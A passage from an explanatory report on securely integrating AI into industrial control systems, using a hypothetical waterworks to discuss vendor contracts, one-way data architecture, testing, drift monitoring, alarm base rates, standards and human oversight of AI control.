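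The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of such additions in May. The group recommends recording who produced each model, which earlier model it came from, its known weaknesses and how data flows to outside services. Documentation on data use may also show whether the vendor uses customers' data to improve the model. The list also includes a hash, a short code calculated from the model file that changes if the file does. The waterworks could use it to check that the model running today is the one it tested, provided it has the file on site. These elements are voluntary too, but buyers can use them to ask for specific information instead of a general description of the supplier's AI.

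In *CISA's Tips on Securely Integrating AI in OT* (2025), GovWin advised US federal contractors to prepare for contract requirements like these. That is a market analyst's forecast, and the CISA and allied guidance creates no such requirements.

### How Rockwell's terms compare

Rockwell's FactoryTalk Design Studio is a good example of a product to check because its AI can write control code. Engineers use this web-based software to manage projects and deploy them to Rockwell's controllers, according to Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Release Notes* (2026). An error they overlook in AI-written code could reach the equipment.

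Rockwell does best on disclosure. Rockwell Automation's *FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, a help page for the software's chat assistant, lists what the Copilot can do, including creating programs and assigning them to controllers. The Copilot can explain safety-related code but cannot modify it. Rockwell has also been open about where its models come from. OEM Magazine reported in *Rockwell Automation's FactoryTalk Design Studio Adds Generative AI Copilot* that the Copilot runs on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and Rockwell has said that its smaller model is based on NVIDIA's.

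However, the standard agreement does not promise a software bill of materials. A water company also cannot rely on a formal statement that Rockwell developed the software securely, because Rockwell limits these statements to US federal agencies, according to Rockwell Automation's *Secure Software Development Attestation*.

Notice of unsafe behaviour is also missing. Rockwell Automation promises to report confirmed security compromises that affect a customer's data in its cloud services, but makes no similar promise about an AI that gives bad advice. Its customers alone are responsible for checking the accuracy of AI output before relying on it. Siemens' *Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2026) also make customers responsible for reviewing output. Such terms make notice more valuable, since the vendor may learn of a recurring error from other customers long before a single operator could find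 it alone.

Rockwell's documents differ on how it may use plant data. Rockwell states on its Copilot help page that it does not use conversations to train its own or Azure OpenAI's models. But its agreement lets it use customers' data to improve its products, and that permission does not require it to anonymise the data first. Customers might also supply project files or usage records, which the help page's assurance may not cover. Siemens is stricter. It may use information derived from customer content to improve products only after combining it with other information so that nobody can identify the original.

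The Copilot relies on a cloud service, which makes it a poor fit for a plant without a constant internet link. Rockwell's smaller model may suit such a plant better, since CDO Magazine reports that its design allows it to run on control-room panels and offline. Dependence on the cloud is also a longer-term risk, because Rockwell may withdraw a service that is no longer commercially viable, while a controller bought at the same time as the service might have another decade of use left. Rockwell must give notice before the withdrawal, and customers then have ten days to download their data.

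The software's Project Access setting determines whether the Copilot and a related AI Agent can read and modify a project. According to Rockwell Automation's *Enable Project Access*, the setting is on by default, and turning it off applies only to one user and the project currently open. If eight engineers shared twelve projects, the plant would have 96 settings to check. Rockwell Automation's *Enable FactoryTalk Design Studio Copilot*, apparently an older help page, describes the same setting as off by default. An infrastructure operator that relied on the old default would need to check the setting again after an update.

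A waterworks or other customer can try to negotiate better terms, such as a bill of materials or notice of unsafe behaviour, but Rockwell would need to agree to them in the order form or in another document that it signs. The order form overrides Rockwell's standard agreement where the two conflict. Conditions that a customer writes into its own purchase order have no effect, and resellers cannot change the agreement.

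## How should AI be connected to a plant, and what data may leave it?

CISA and its partners prefer that infrastructure operators use a push-based architecture, in which the plant sends data out to the AI system and the AI has no standing access to the control network. The guidance uses the verbs "encourage" and "prefer", so it allows other designs.

The agencies describe this design in only a few sentences. Britain's NCSC gives more detail on how to build it in *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which it published in January 2026 with every co-author of the AI guidance except the NSA. The principles cover OT connections in general, and NCSC presents them as goals, not minimum requirements.

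### How data reaches the AI

Suppose the waterworks buys a cloud service that predicts bearing failures. The data could travel as follows:

1. Sensors send vibration readings to the historian inside the OT network, as they did before.
2. Software next to the historian picks out what the model needs, perhaps an hourly average and peak for each pump. The agencies recommend moving only "required features or summaries".
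3. The software opens a connection outwards and sends the data to a server in the demilitarised zone (DMZ), the intermediate zone between the plant and office networks. A firewall refuses any connection that starts from the other side.
4. The server acts as a staging buffer. It checks that the data have the expected format and plausible values, and logs what left the plant and when.
5. The AI service collects the data from the buffer, with a login that works nowhere else.
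6. The service sends its forecast to a maintenance planner, who decides whether to order a bearing.

The agencies call for "audited staging buffers" but do not define them. NCSC recommends something similar, a second historian in the DMZ. The plant copies its readings there through a one-way transfer, and office systems query the copy without reaching the original.

A connection opened from inside the plant can still carry replies back in, just as a web browser receives the page it asked for. The plant no longer has to accept incoming connections, but a compromised server in the DMZ could still send a malicious reply. To block replies as well, the plant can use a one-way protocol enforced by network rules, or a data diode, whose hardware lets data through in only one direction. Misconfiguring a diode cannot reverse it. The plant may also be able to keep a diode link running when it cuts its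 other connections during an attack. NCSC suggests considering hardware controls for high-threat or high-risk sites, but the AI guidance does not require them.

### Which attacks the design blocks

The waterworks could instead let the AI service log into its SCADA server and read the same data there. The two designs would fare differently under attack:

| Event | AI logs into the control network | Plant pushes data out |
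|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the AI supplier's login | The thief can enter the control network | The thief can read the copied data |
| Someone scans the internet for a way in | The scan may find the AI's remote-access connection | The AI adds no route into the plant |
| Someone takes over the AI | The attacker can send commands if the AI's account allows it | The attacker can send the planner false forecasts |
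| Someone steals data from the supplier | The thief gets whatever the service collected | The thief gets whatever the plant sent |
| Someone falsifies the sensor readings | The forecasts are wrong | The forecasts are wrong |

The push-based design removes the direct routes into the plant in the first three cases. It makes no difference in the last two, except that the plant may have sent out less data than the service would have collected itself.

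Attackers have already exploited insecure remote access that plants gave to vendors and staff, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a guide that five US bodies wrote mainly for government organisations. An AI supplier's permanent login would be another connection of this kind. Zero trust security assumes that an attacker has already got in, so every user and device has to prove its right to access, even from inside the network. The guide describes OT systems pushing data out as the usual pattern, which agrees with the AI guidance. But CISA also warns against relying on network separation alone, because people misconfigure networks, write overly generous access rules and bridge gaps meant to isolate the plant.

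Suppliers can also bypass the approved route. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, from Britain's NCSC and its partners, mentions devices with built-in 4G modems, which can give a third party unrestricted remote access. ASD's ACSC gives the example of licence renewals that require critical parts of the OT network to connect to the internet. It suggests testing new equipment by plugging it in, recording its network traffic and checking whether it tries to contact a remote address. The waterworks could do this with a smart vibration sensor before installing it.

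### When the AI has to send commands

One-way data flow out of the plant works for AI that gives advice, because a person can act on a forecast, but not for AI that controls the process. A cloud model that adjusted the chlorine set point would need a path into the plant for its commands, and an attacker might use the same path.

CISA and its partners offer no complete design for this case, but they advise infrastructure operators to approve new connections and route them through the existing DMZ or jump host, a hardened computer that remote users must log into before they can reach the plant. They also advise limiting active control without a human in the loop, partly because of delays.

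NCSC recommends a written business case for approving the connection. It should explain why the plant needs the connection, the benefits, the acceptable risk and the consequences of a compromise. It should also name a senior person who owns the risk, and address whether the connection would make the plant depend on outside services, which would make the plant harder to isolate.

Jump hosts suit people better than software. In the zero trust guide, CISA recommends that jump hosts require multifactor authentication, such as a password plus a physical key. That is practical for an engineer who logs in for an hour, but awkward for software that sends a new set point every ten seconds.

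A gateway that accepts only one kind of message would suit software better. NCSC recommends checking traffic against a fixed description of valid structures and values. The waterworks' gateway might accept a chlorine set point between 0.4 and 0.8 milligrams per litre and reject everything else. Where the PLC supports it, the waterworks could also set permissions for individual data points, as the zero trust guide suggests, so that the AI could write only that value. A compromised AI could still send the worst value in the permitted range, so engineers would need to make sure the whole range was safe.

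Adding a second diode that points into the plant would not solve the problem, because the pair restores two-way communication and software inside the plant still has to process whatever arrives. NCSC calls this arrangement an "anti-pattern", a common design that engineers should avoid.

NCSC is also stricter than the AI guidance about which systems may give commands. It advises that monitoring, analytics and business systems should have no direct control over OT. A cloud service that forecast water demand and set the pump speeds would conflict with that advice. The waterworks could use the service only for forecasting and have a controller inside the plant set the pump speeds.

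A plant can also host the AI on site, which keeps the data in the plant and removes the dependence on an internet link. CISA and its partners do not insist on this, but they advise keeping control of critical functions wherever the AI runs. However, an attacker who compromises an on-site model is already inside the plant's outer defences, so the AI needs its own restricted part of the network.

An on-site model also needs updates from outside. The zero trust guide recommends updating security software through a staging server in the DMZ, which downloads the updates and passes them on. The same arrangement could work for AI models.

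### How much delay matters

The agencies warn that AI may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, especially if it takes an active part in control. They give no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a reading takes 80 milliseconds to travel to a cloud service and back, and the model takes another 40 to respond, for a total of 120 milliseconds. Suppose also that the internet link sometimes fails for five minutes.

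| Task | Effect of a 120-millisecond delay | Effect of a five-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling pressure every 100 milliseconds | The answer arrives after the next reading | 3,000 missed adjustments |
| Adjusting the chlorine dose every 10 seconds | The delay takes up 1.2% of the interval | 30 missed adjustments |
| Forecasting a failure 30 days ahead | None that anyone would notice | The outage uses up about 0.01% of the warning time |

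Cloud hosting is therefore fine for the forecast and unsuitable for the pressure loop. The chlorine loop is a less clear case. It easily tolerates the normal delay, so a short demonstration might go well, but an outage could leave the dose wrong for several minutes. An infrastructure operator should ask about the longest likely interruption as well as the average delay.

Hosting a model on site avoids the delay of sending data to the cloud, but the model still needs time to respond. The LLM agents that Vyas and Mercangöz tested took seconds or minutes for each decision, so they would be too slow for the pressure loop even on a computer next to the pump. A small predictive model inside a PLC might be fast enough.

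Security measures can also add delay. NCSC notes that time-sensitive links may need lightweight encryption or simpler authentication, and that operators sometimes leave out a security control because it would slow the process too much. They need other defences to compensate. Delay tests should therefore run with the security measures switched on, since a system that meets its deadline without them may miss it once they are added.

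### Engineering records

CISA and its partners single out two kinds of plant data for protection. The first is engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, asset inventories, control logic and safety information. ASD's ACSC says this information is unlikely to change within five years and may remain valid for 20 or more. It gives the example of knowing that a certain address in a control system belongs to a circuit breaker. At the waterworks, someone who knew which address held the chlorine set point could prepare a harmful command long before gaining access to the control system.

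Attackers often don't need to enter the OT network to find such records, because there are copies in emails, on laptops and with vendors. An outside AI service can hold copies too. An engineer who uploads a PLC program to a public chatbot to find a bug has sent the plant's control logic to another company. The AI guidance advises against sharing sensitive data with AI models, especially on systems that outsiders host or control.

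Other allied advice is for infrastructure operators to collect more of these records. CISA's *Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025) recommends an inventory of OT equipment and lists 14 high-priority details to record for each item, including its network address, operating system, location and user accounts. NCSC's architecture guidance builds on this with a "definitive record" of how everything connects. An operator needs such a record to judge what a new AI connection could expose, but NCSC warns that the record is a high-value target.

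If the waterworks gave the whole record to an LLM, staff could ask which controllers run an outdated operating system, but so could an attacker who got access to the chatbot. If the waterworks wants this ability, it would be safer to run the model on site and limit its use to people already allowed to see the record.

### Process readings

The second kind is ephemeral data, such as pressures, temperatures and flow rates. Individual readings soon go out of date, but together they can reveal trade secrets or patterns of activity. A factory's water use might show when its shifts begin and when production is rising.

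A trained AI model can preserve these patterns. Suppose a supplier trains a model to forecast demand from a year of the waterworks' flow readings. Training adjusts the model's internal values to fit the data, so if demand jumps at 5 a.m. on weekdays because the factory opens, the model may learn to predict that jump. Even if the waterworks later deletes the readings, the pattern remains in the model, and someone with access to the model might recover it by asking for forecasts.

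The agencies say only that data "may" persist in this way, and they do not estimate how much a model retains. The waterworks can reduce the risk by sending summaries, or by using a model that does not train on its data. Even then, the supplier might store the readings it receives, so the waterworks would also need to limit how long the supplier keeps them.

The zero trust guide calls for encrypting data that flows into or out of the control network. Its more relaxed advice is about traffic between devices with limited resources, where CISA describes frequent updates to process values as "often less sensitive" and not worth encrypting if computing power is scarce. A year of pressure readings on a supplier's server may reveal a lot, even though a single reading inside the plant reveals little. NCSC calls this an aggregation risk, because someone can combine individually harmless pieces of information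 into something useful for an attack.

NCSC recommends removing sensitive material from data before it leaves the OT network and checking that the data is suitable for storage outside. For the bearing service, the waterworks could replace site and pump names with codes without giving the supplier the key, since the supplier can detect bearing wear without knowing which town a pump serves.

### Cloud providers and foreign law

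CISA and its partners say infrastructure operators should know where their training data is and keep it under their control. Operators should also find out how AI vendors access the data, particularly from the cloud or from abroad.

The agencies warn that companies based in foreign countries may have to obey government directions that conflict with a customer's interests. They name no countries and do not advise against foreign suppliers. Because the warning concerns where the company is based, keeping data in a local data centre may not be enough if a foreign company runs it. Encryption with keys that only the waterworks holds would protect stored files, but an ordinary AI service has to decrypt the data to use it. It is more dependable to withhold data that would cause serious harm if another government obtained it.

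Cloud contracts should state who is responsible for AI security and cover data protection, access, incident response and audits. The agencies also advise infrastructure operators to validate these clauses. A waterworks might, for example, ask the provider for a log of everyone who opened its data last month. Operators should also look for terms that weaken the plant's defences. NCSC gives the example of a supplier that requires 24-hour remote access, which prevents the plant from opening the connection only when someone needs it.

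### Poisoned data

A one-way connection does not protect the AI from bad data. The agencies warn that data poisoning can be accidental as well as deliberate. For example, a technician might leave a sensor in test mode. The agencies also caution against depending on synthetic data, which might omit the unusual behaviour of real pumps.

NCSC's architecture guidance recommends several ways to protect the integrity of OT information, including limits on who can change it, a history of every version, and digital signatures that reveal tampering.

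The staging buffer in the DMZ adds another place where an attacker could alter the data, but the original readings would remain in the plant's historian. The waterworks can compare a sample of the DMZ copy with the originals before each round of training. This would not catch a faulty sensor or an attacker inside the plant, because both copies would contain the same false readings. To catch those, a technician needs to compare the readings with a separate instrument at the pump.

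## How should AI be tested, governed and monitored?

CISA and its partners advise infrastructure operators to set up a governance structure for AI, with clear policies, procedures and accountability for the decisions AI makes or influences. This is needed because technicians will compare the AI's data with a separate instrument only if that is part of their job.

### Who is accountable

The agencies say commitment from senior leaders, including the chief executive and the chief information security officer, is essential. These leaders can refuse a purchase or fund years of maintenance, which engineers usually cannot do. Specialists in OT, IT and AI help identify what could go wrong in the plant, and the security team helps write the rules that protect plant data. The governance structure should also include any AI vendors that the infrastructure operator needs for oversight, from procurement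 to daily operation.

The agencies say data owners, model developers and end users should all understand their tasks, because otherwise an accident could lead to confusion over responsibility and liability. But they do not say who should have the final word on any decision. They write that "humans are responsible for functional safety" without saying which humans, and their list of key stakeholders has no separate entry for functional safety engineers. If the bearing model missed a failure, everyone on the list might have played some part without anyone having a clear duty to answer for it.

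The waterworks could close this gap by giving each decision to one named person. The operations manager might decide when the model goes live, the security lead might approve its connections, and any shift supervisor might be allowed to switch it off without asking permission. The chief executive would accept the remaining risk.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), assigns duties more precisely. It separates developers, who create or adapt AI, from the organisations that deploy it and those that control its data. One organisation can have several roles. A waterworks that bought a finished bearing model would have a deployer's duties, but if it adapted the model, it would also have a developer's duties, including keeping an audit trail of the model's design.

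### Adding AI to existing audits and risk assessments

CISA and its partners recommend assessing AI within a plant's existing processes for risk, vulnerabilities and monitoring. The waterworks could add "bearing model misses a failure" to its risk register, with a likelihood, a consequence and an owner. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft for NIST, describes how organisations can use such registers to inform a company-wide risk profile that senior leaders oversee. The draft covers technology risks in general, but the method would suit AI.

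Some of the security checks are specific to AI. The agencies recommend recording connections to AI systems and tracking which devices and accounts send data out. They also suggest inspecting prompts and outputs with data loss prevention software, which could stop a technician from pasting a network diagram into a public chatbot. For threat assessments, they recommend using ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US non-profit MITRE, alongside MITRE's better-known catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of its own taxonomy of attacks on AI, focused on agents, and it is taking comments until 18 December.

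An infrastructure operator can audit the AI or obtain proof that the vendor has done so. Relying on the vendor's audit is cheaper, but that audit may not cover, for example, the link between the model and an old controller at a waterworks.

The agencies call for "regular" audits without giving an interval. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gives a range for "regularly", from continuous, daily or weekly action where the risk is high to quarterly or annual action where it is lower. In January, ETSI (2026) announced a method for automated, continuous assessment and argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for AI that changes through updates and retraining.

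### The test sequence

CISA and its partners advise testing AI first on dedicated test equipment. Early trials should be simple and low-fidelity because engineers can repeat them quickly. Later trials should use more realistic systems, including hardware in the loop, where real control equipment runs against a simulation of the process. The AI should move into the live plant for further tests only after "sufficient" testing of this kind.

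Suppose the waterworks wants to test AI that adjusts the chlorine dose:

| Stage | What the waterworks does | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity trial | Feeds last year's readings to the model on an office computer | Absurd doses; crashes when a reading is missing | How the water would respond to the model's own doses |
| Virtual controller | Connects the model to a software copy of the PLC | Commands in the wrong units; conflicts with the PLC's logic | Physical effects; quirks of the real equipment |
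| Hardware in the loop | Connects the model to a spare PLC while a computer simulates the pipes and sensor | Delays; incompatible equipment; behaviour after a lost connection | Anything the simulation leaves out, such as a dirty sensor |
| Limited production | Lets the model adjust the dose within a narrow range on staffed day shifts | Real interference; extra work for the control room | Rare events that don't happen during the trial |

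The agencies recommend using virtual controllers to speed up testing when a test does not need to model physical effects. They don't describe how to limit the production stage of testing. The waterworks could begin by recording the doses the AI would have chosen while the existing controls still set the actual doses. That would be safe, but it would not show how the plant responds to the AI's commands, so the waterworks would still need a cautious trial with the AI in control.

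Realistic tests need realistic data, but the agencies advise against exposing production data in test systems, because test computers often have weaker protection. ETSI tells developers to keep non-public training data only in their training and development environments. Invented data may leave out the odd readings that would confuse the model. The waterworks could remove names and locations from real recordings, or protect the test computer as carefully as it protects the historian.

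Many small infrastructure operators have no test rig. The agencies suggest that these operators could work with vendors to understand how the vendors test their systems, including whether the tests cover dependencies such as operating system versions and protocols. A system that passes tests on a current operating system may not work on a 12-year-old control room computer. ETSI expects more of the deploying organisation, which has to test the system before deployment with the developer's support. ETSI also recommends using independent security testers.

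Even a long trial in the live plant may not show whether a model catches failures. A company with ten generators, each with a 1% chance of failing in any given month, should expect 1.2 failures a year and has a 30% chance of seeing none. To be 95% confident that a model detects at least 90% of failures, the company would need to see it catch 29 in a row, which would take about 24 years. Vendors can pool failures from many customers, but that evidence is only useful if the model was not trained on the same machines, as Vieira and colleagues' work on bearings showed.

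A new version of the model can also make earlier test results obsolete. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. Plant operators would also need to repeat their own tests of timing and process behaviour.

### Inventories and logs

Once the AI is running, CISA and its partners advise keeping an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on it. It is easy to neglect the systems that rely on the AI. At the waterworks, for example, the bearing model's forecasts might feed a maintenance schedule that triggers orders for spare parts, so someone who switched off the model without knowing this could also stop the orders.

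The agencies also recommend logging the AI's inputs and outputs, with timestamps. A useful entry might record that at 02:14 version 3.2 of the bearing model received an average vibration reading of 2.4 millimetres per second for pump 4 and recommended replacing the bearing within 21 days. The version number matters because a later version might make a different recommendation from the same reading. Logging the output itself is important for LLMs because running the same prompt again may not reproduce it.

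The AI should have its own identity in the logs, distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. If it shared the maintenance team's login, an investigator could not tell whether a technician or the AI had made a harmful set point change. A separate account also makes it easier to restrict the AI's permissions or revoke its access without locking out staff.

Such logs need the same protection as the historian because they hold many of the same readings. The agencies do not say how long to keep them, but the waterworks would need logs that go back far enough to investigate a slow decline.

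### Detecting changes in the AI

CISA and its partners advise setting safe operating bounds for OT devices, which can help reveal drift, an attack or harmful changes to a model. They say operators can move from fixed set points to anomaly detection as their processes mature. Keeping the fixed limits alongside anomaly detection would be safer, because a detector that learns from data can also drift.

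The agencies give an example of monitoring for a predictive maintenance system that can only read plant data. It uses statistical process control, a method from manufacturing, to find outliers in the downtime that the AI predicts. The waterworks could apply it like this:

1. During testing, the model predicts each week how many hours of pump downtime to expect in the following week. The predictions average 6 hours, with a standard deviation of 1 hour.
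2. Engineers set control limits three standard deviations either side of the average, at 3 and 9 hours.
3. One week the model predicts 14 hours. The monitoring software alerts an engineer.
4. The engineer checks the pumps, the sensors and any recent changes to the model.

If the predictions are independent and follow a normal distribution, chance alone will cause an alert about once in seven years. These limits are slow to detect small changes. If the average prediction rises to 7 hours and stays there, the software will take 44 weeks on average to raise an alert. Engineers often add a rule for runs, such as an alert after eight predictions in a row on the same side of the average. That rule alone would detect the same rise in about 19 weeks on average, but it would also raise a false alert roughly every five years.

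An alert could mean that either the model or the pumps have changed. A prediction of 14 hours, for example, might be an error or a genuine warning. It is more dangerous if the model stops recognising worn bearings, because its predictions may then look normal and stay within the limits while the pumps deteriorate. The waterworks would therefore also need to monitor the incoming readings and compare each prediction with what the technicians later found.

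Accidental drift and deliberate poisoning can both appear as a gradual loss of accuracy. *AI Data Security*, a paper from the NSA and its partners, treats both as data security risks. If accuracy falls, staff can check the logged inputs for an innocent cause, such as a new pump speed, before retraining the model on data that an attacker may have altered.

The agencies recommend showing the AI's performance on the screens control-room staff already use, regularly testing the system with simulated attacks, and reviewing the results with vendors, governance boards and control-room operators.

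### How many alarms are true

CISA and its partners say it is vital to understand when an AI system can fail. They advise estimating how often it raises false alarms and how often it misses real problems, and comparing the false alarms with "the base rate of true positives".

Suppose an AI system checks generators once a month, and that a generator fails after 1% of these checks. The system detects 90% of the coming failures and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy generators. Over 1,000 generator-months:

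1. There are 10 failures and 990 generator-months without one.
2. The system detects 90% of the 10 failures, which gives 9 true alarms.
3. It raises false alarms in 5% of the other 990 generator-months, which gives 49.5, or about 50.
4. Of roughly 59 alarms, 9 are true. That is about 15%.

A salesperson could truthfully advertise 90% detection and a 5% false-positive rate, yet about six out of seven alarms would be wrong. Healthy generators outnumber failing ones by 99 to 1, so a 5% error rate among them produces more alarms than the failures do. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, because this system is right about 95% of the time, while one that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time.

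If *b* is the failure rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Most alarms are true only when *f* is below *db*/(1 − *b*). Here that is 0.009/0.99, or about 0.9%.

| False-positive rate | False alarms per 1,000 generator-months | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.5 | 15% |
| 2% | 19.8 | 31% |
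| 0.9% | 8.9 | 50% |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 90% |

Catching more failures would hardly increase the share of alarms that are true. Even if the system caught every failure, only 17% of its alarms would be true if its false-positive rate stayed at 5%. Reducing false alarms is more effective, but raising the alarm limit to do so usually means missing more failures, so a vendor should give the detection and false-positive rates for the same setting.

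The same problem weakens the agencies' generator example, which requires erroneous alarms to be "rare". A company with ten generators and the system above would get about seven alarms a year, six of them false. A manager could reasonably call that rare, but the maintenance crew would learn that most alarms are false.

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what each alarm leads to. If each alarm leads to a £500 inspection and each failure costs £100,000, then 59 inspections cost about £29,500 and could prevent up to £900,000 of damage, so the system would be well worth having. It might not be worth having if each alarm shut down the generator for two days.

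A second, independent check can make it more likely that an alarm is true. The agencies suggest training staff to validate AI output with other evidence, such as a temperature sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. Suppose a temperature check confirms 95% of the true alarms and only 10% of the false ones. That leaves about 8.6 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 63% are now true, but detection falls from 90% to 85.5%. The improvement also depends on the two checks failing in different cases, so looking again at the same faulty vibration sensor would not help.

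### Whether explanations help

An engineer who gets an alarm will want to know why the AI raised it. CISA and its partners distinguish explainability (why an AI made a particular decision) from transparency (how the whole system works). They encourage infrastructure operators to explore models and tools that make decisions easier to understand. But they say it is "an open question" whether these techniques are adequate for OT, partly because the tools are meant to help AI developers understand their models.

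In their advice on staff training, the agencies suggest asking for AI outputs that document how the system reached its decision, so that people can better understand and validate them. But De Silva and colleagues' tests suggested that convincing explanations of ordinary alarms do not guarantee good advice on unfamiliar ones.

Staff can still use an explanation to decide what to check. If the bearing model attributes an alarm to high-frequency vibration at pump 4, a technician can measure that vibration with a handheld meter. The measurement, not the explanation, is then the evidence for replacing the bearing. A fixed limit or a short set of rules avoids much of this difficulty.

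### Are AI standards built for IT?

The agencies write that international AI standards are broadly aligned with IT environments, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They nevertheless list three ETSI documents as leading standards and advise infrastructure operators to judge whether these apply to their plants. All three fit the agencies' description:

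- **TS 104 223** sets baseline security requirements. ETSI adopted its successor, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, five days after the agencies published their guidance, so the listed version is already out of date. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the new one and withdraw any conflicting standards.
- **TR 104 128**, published in May 2025, gives examples of how to meet those requirements. Its scenarios are a chatbot, a fraud detection system, a commercial LLM and an open-access LLM. None is an industrial plant.
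- **TR 104 048** covers the supply of training data. According to ETSI's summary, it reviews how developers obtain data and looks for gaps in the methods that protect its integrity. The subject is not new, since ETSI's *Data Supply Chain Security* (2021) had the same title.

The new European standard contains much that a plant could use, including an inventory of assets and their connections, logs, tests before deployment and the ability to restore a known good state. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces it partly to the 2023 guidelines from NCSC-UK and CISA, which helps explain the overlap. But the standard has no requirements for control timing or the safety of a physical process. A company could follow its rules for recovering a hacked AI system without deciding what a chlorine pump should do during the recovery.

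The agencies' description fits the work of ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, less well. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, appeared nearly two years before the guidance, but the agencies do not include it among their leading standards. It considers three ways of combining AI with safety functions. At the waterworks, they might look like this:

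- An ML model decides when to cut power to the chlorine pump.
- AI sets the normal chlorine dose, and a conventional device cuts the power if the level passes a fixed limit.
- Engineers use AI to help design the logic of that device.

The arrangement with a conventional cut-off best fits the agencies' warning against letting LLMs make safety decisions. However, TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information and methods but no requirements that a product could be certified against.

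Requirements should come in a series called TS 22440. Part 1 will cover the same three arrangements, for use with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. BSI, the British standards body, adds that it will include details specific to machine learning and consider how security threats can affect safety. The series appears unfinished. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April 2026, according to a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

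NIST is at an earlier stage with a profile for critical infrastructure, which would adapt its general AI risk framework to plants and similar systems. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a concept note of 7 April, states that the profile will address deterministic behaviour, explainability, fail-safe operation, rigorous testing and old equipment. The new ETSI standard also covers testing and recommends explainable outputs, but it has no provisions on deterministic behaviour or old equipment. The NIST note treats explainability as a stringent requirement of the sector, whereas CISA and its partners doubt that current tools can provide it.

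NIST does not appear to have published a draft of this profile since then. It has released a preliminary draft of a separate Cyber AI Profile, but that one organises AI security under the headings of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Infrastructure operators can join a group that gives NIST feedback on the infrastructure profile, according to the project's web page, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*.

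Companies are adopting AI without waiting for these documents. In *Load-Bearing*, published a year after the guidance, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks, and that "few guardrails have emerged". For now, a waterworks could cover security by writing the ETSI requirements into its contract with an AI supplier. It would need to take its safety requirements from the existing functional safety standards, which is easier if the safety functions contain no AI.

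## Which decisions should stay with people, and can people supervise the rest?

CISA and its partners reserve safety decisions for people. "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety," they write at the start of their fourth principle. Elsewhere they say that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and that infrastructure operators should limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

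The agencies come closest to a prohibition in their advice on LLMs, though, like the rest of the document, it is voluntary. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that hallucinations would give control-room operators false information. Test results support their reasoning, since even the best LLM that De Silva and colleagues tested chose the wrong action for about a quarter of the questions.

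The agencies do not define "safety decision". At the waterworks, the term would presumably cover the chlorine level at which the dosing pump loses power, whether to bypass that cut-off during maintenance, and whether to restart the pump after the cut-off has tripped. It would not normally cover the order of routine repairs.

An LLM can also influence a safety decision that a person formally makes, as happened when the chatbot gave a technician the wrong temperature limit and the technician left a hot pump running. A waterworks could follow the wording of the advice and still have this problem. It would be safer to require staff to take safety limits from the manual or an approved procedure, even if they use an LLM to find the page.

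It is also unclear which other kinds of machine learning "AI such as LLMs" covers. The agencies' table of uses includes small models in PLCs that help maintain "a known safe state", which sounds close to a safety function. The two passages are compatible if the model only helps keep the process away from its limits and conventional equipment enforces those limits.

### Active AI is not banned

The table also lists load balancing by models inside local controllers. These controllers control the equipment directly, often in cycles too short for anyone to approve each action. The agencies therefore accept some AI control without a person's approval, although they don't say how much.

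The agencies also urge caution with AI that is "actively updating control logic", because problems can escalate before control-room operators notice them. This use is more intrusive than choosing a chlorine dose, since the AI changes the rules the controller follows.

### Oversight of passive and active AI

For passive AI, which only gives recommendations, the agencies suggest using the plant's existing change management process. At the waterworks, this might work as follows:

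1. The bearing model recommends replacing the bearing on pump 4 within 21 days.
2. A maintenance planner opens a change request and attaches the vibration readings.
3. An engineer measures the vibration with a handheld meter and checks whether the town can do without pump 4 for a day.
4. The shift supervisor approves the work, and a technician replaces the bearing.
5. The technician records how worn the old bearing was, which shows whether the model was right.

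This suits a model that makes a few recommendations a month. A model that recommended a new chlorine dose every 15 minutes would produce 96 requests a day, and nobody would examine them all with the same care.

For active AI, the agencies suggest three ways to bring a person in. They give no examples, but the waterworks could apply them to AI that controls the chlorine dose:

- **Safety thresholds.** The AI can choose any dose between 0.4 and 0.8 milligrams per litre. A dose outside that range needs a person's approval.
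- **Alternative sensors.** A second chlorine sensor, which the AI does not use, measures the same water. If the two readings differ by more than a set amount, the system calls the control-room operator.
- **State changes.** When the works switches to another river intake or restarts after maintenance, the AI waits for a person to confirm that it may resume control.

The agencies call all of this "human-in-the-loop" decision-making. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses narrower terms. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when needed, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews overall results. In these terms, the chlorine system has a person on the loop most of the time and in the loop only at certain points.

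### Is there enough time to step in?

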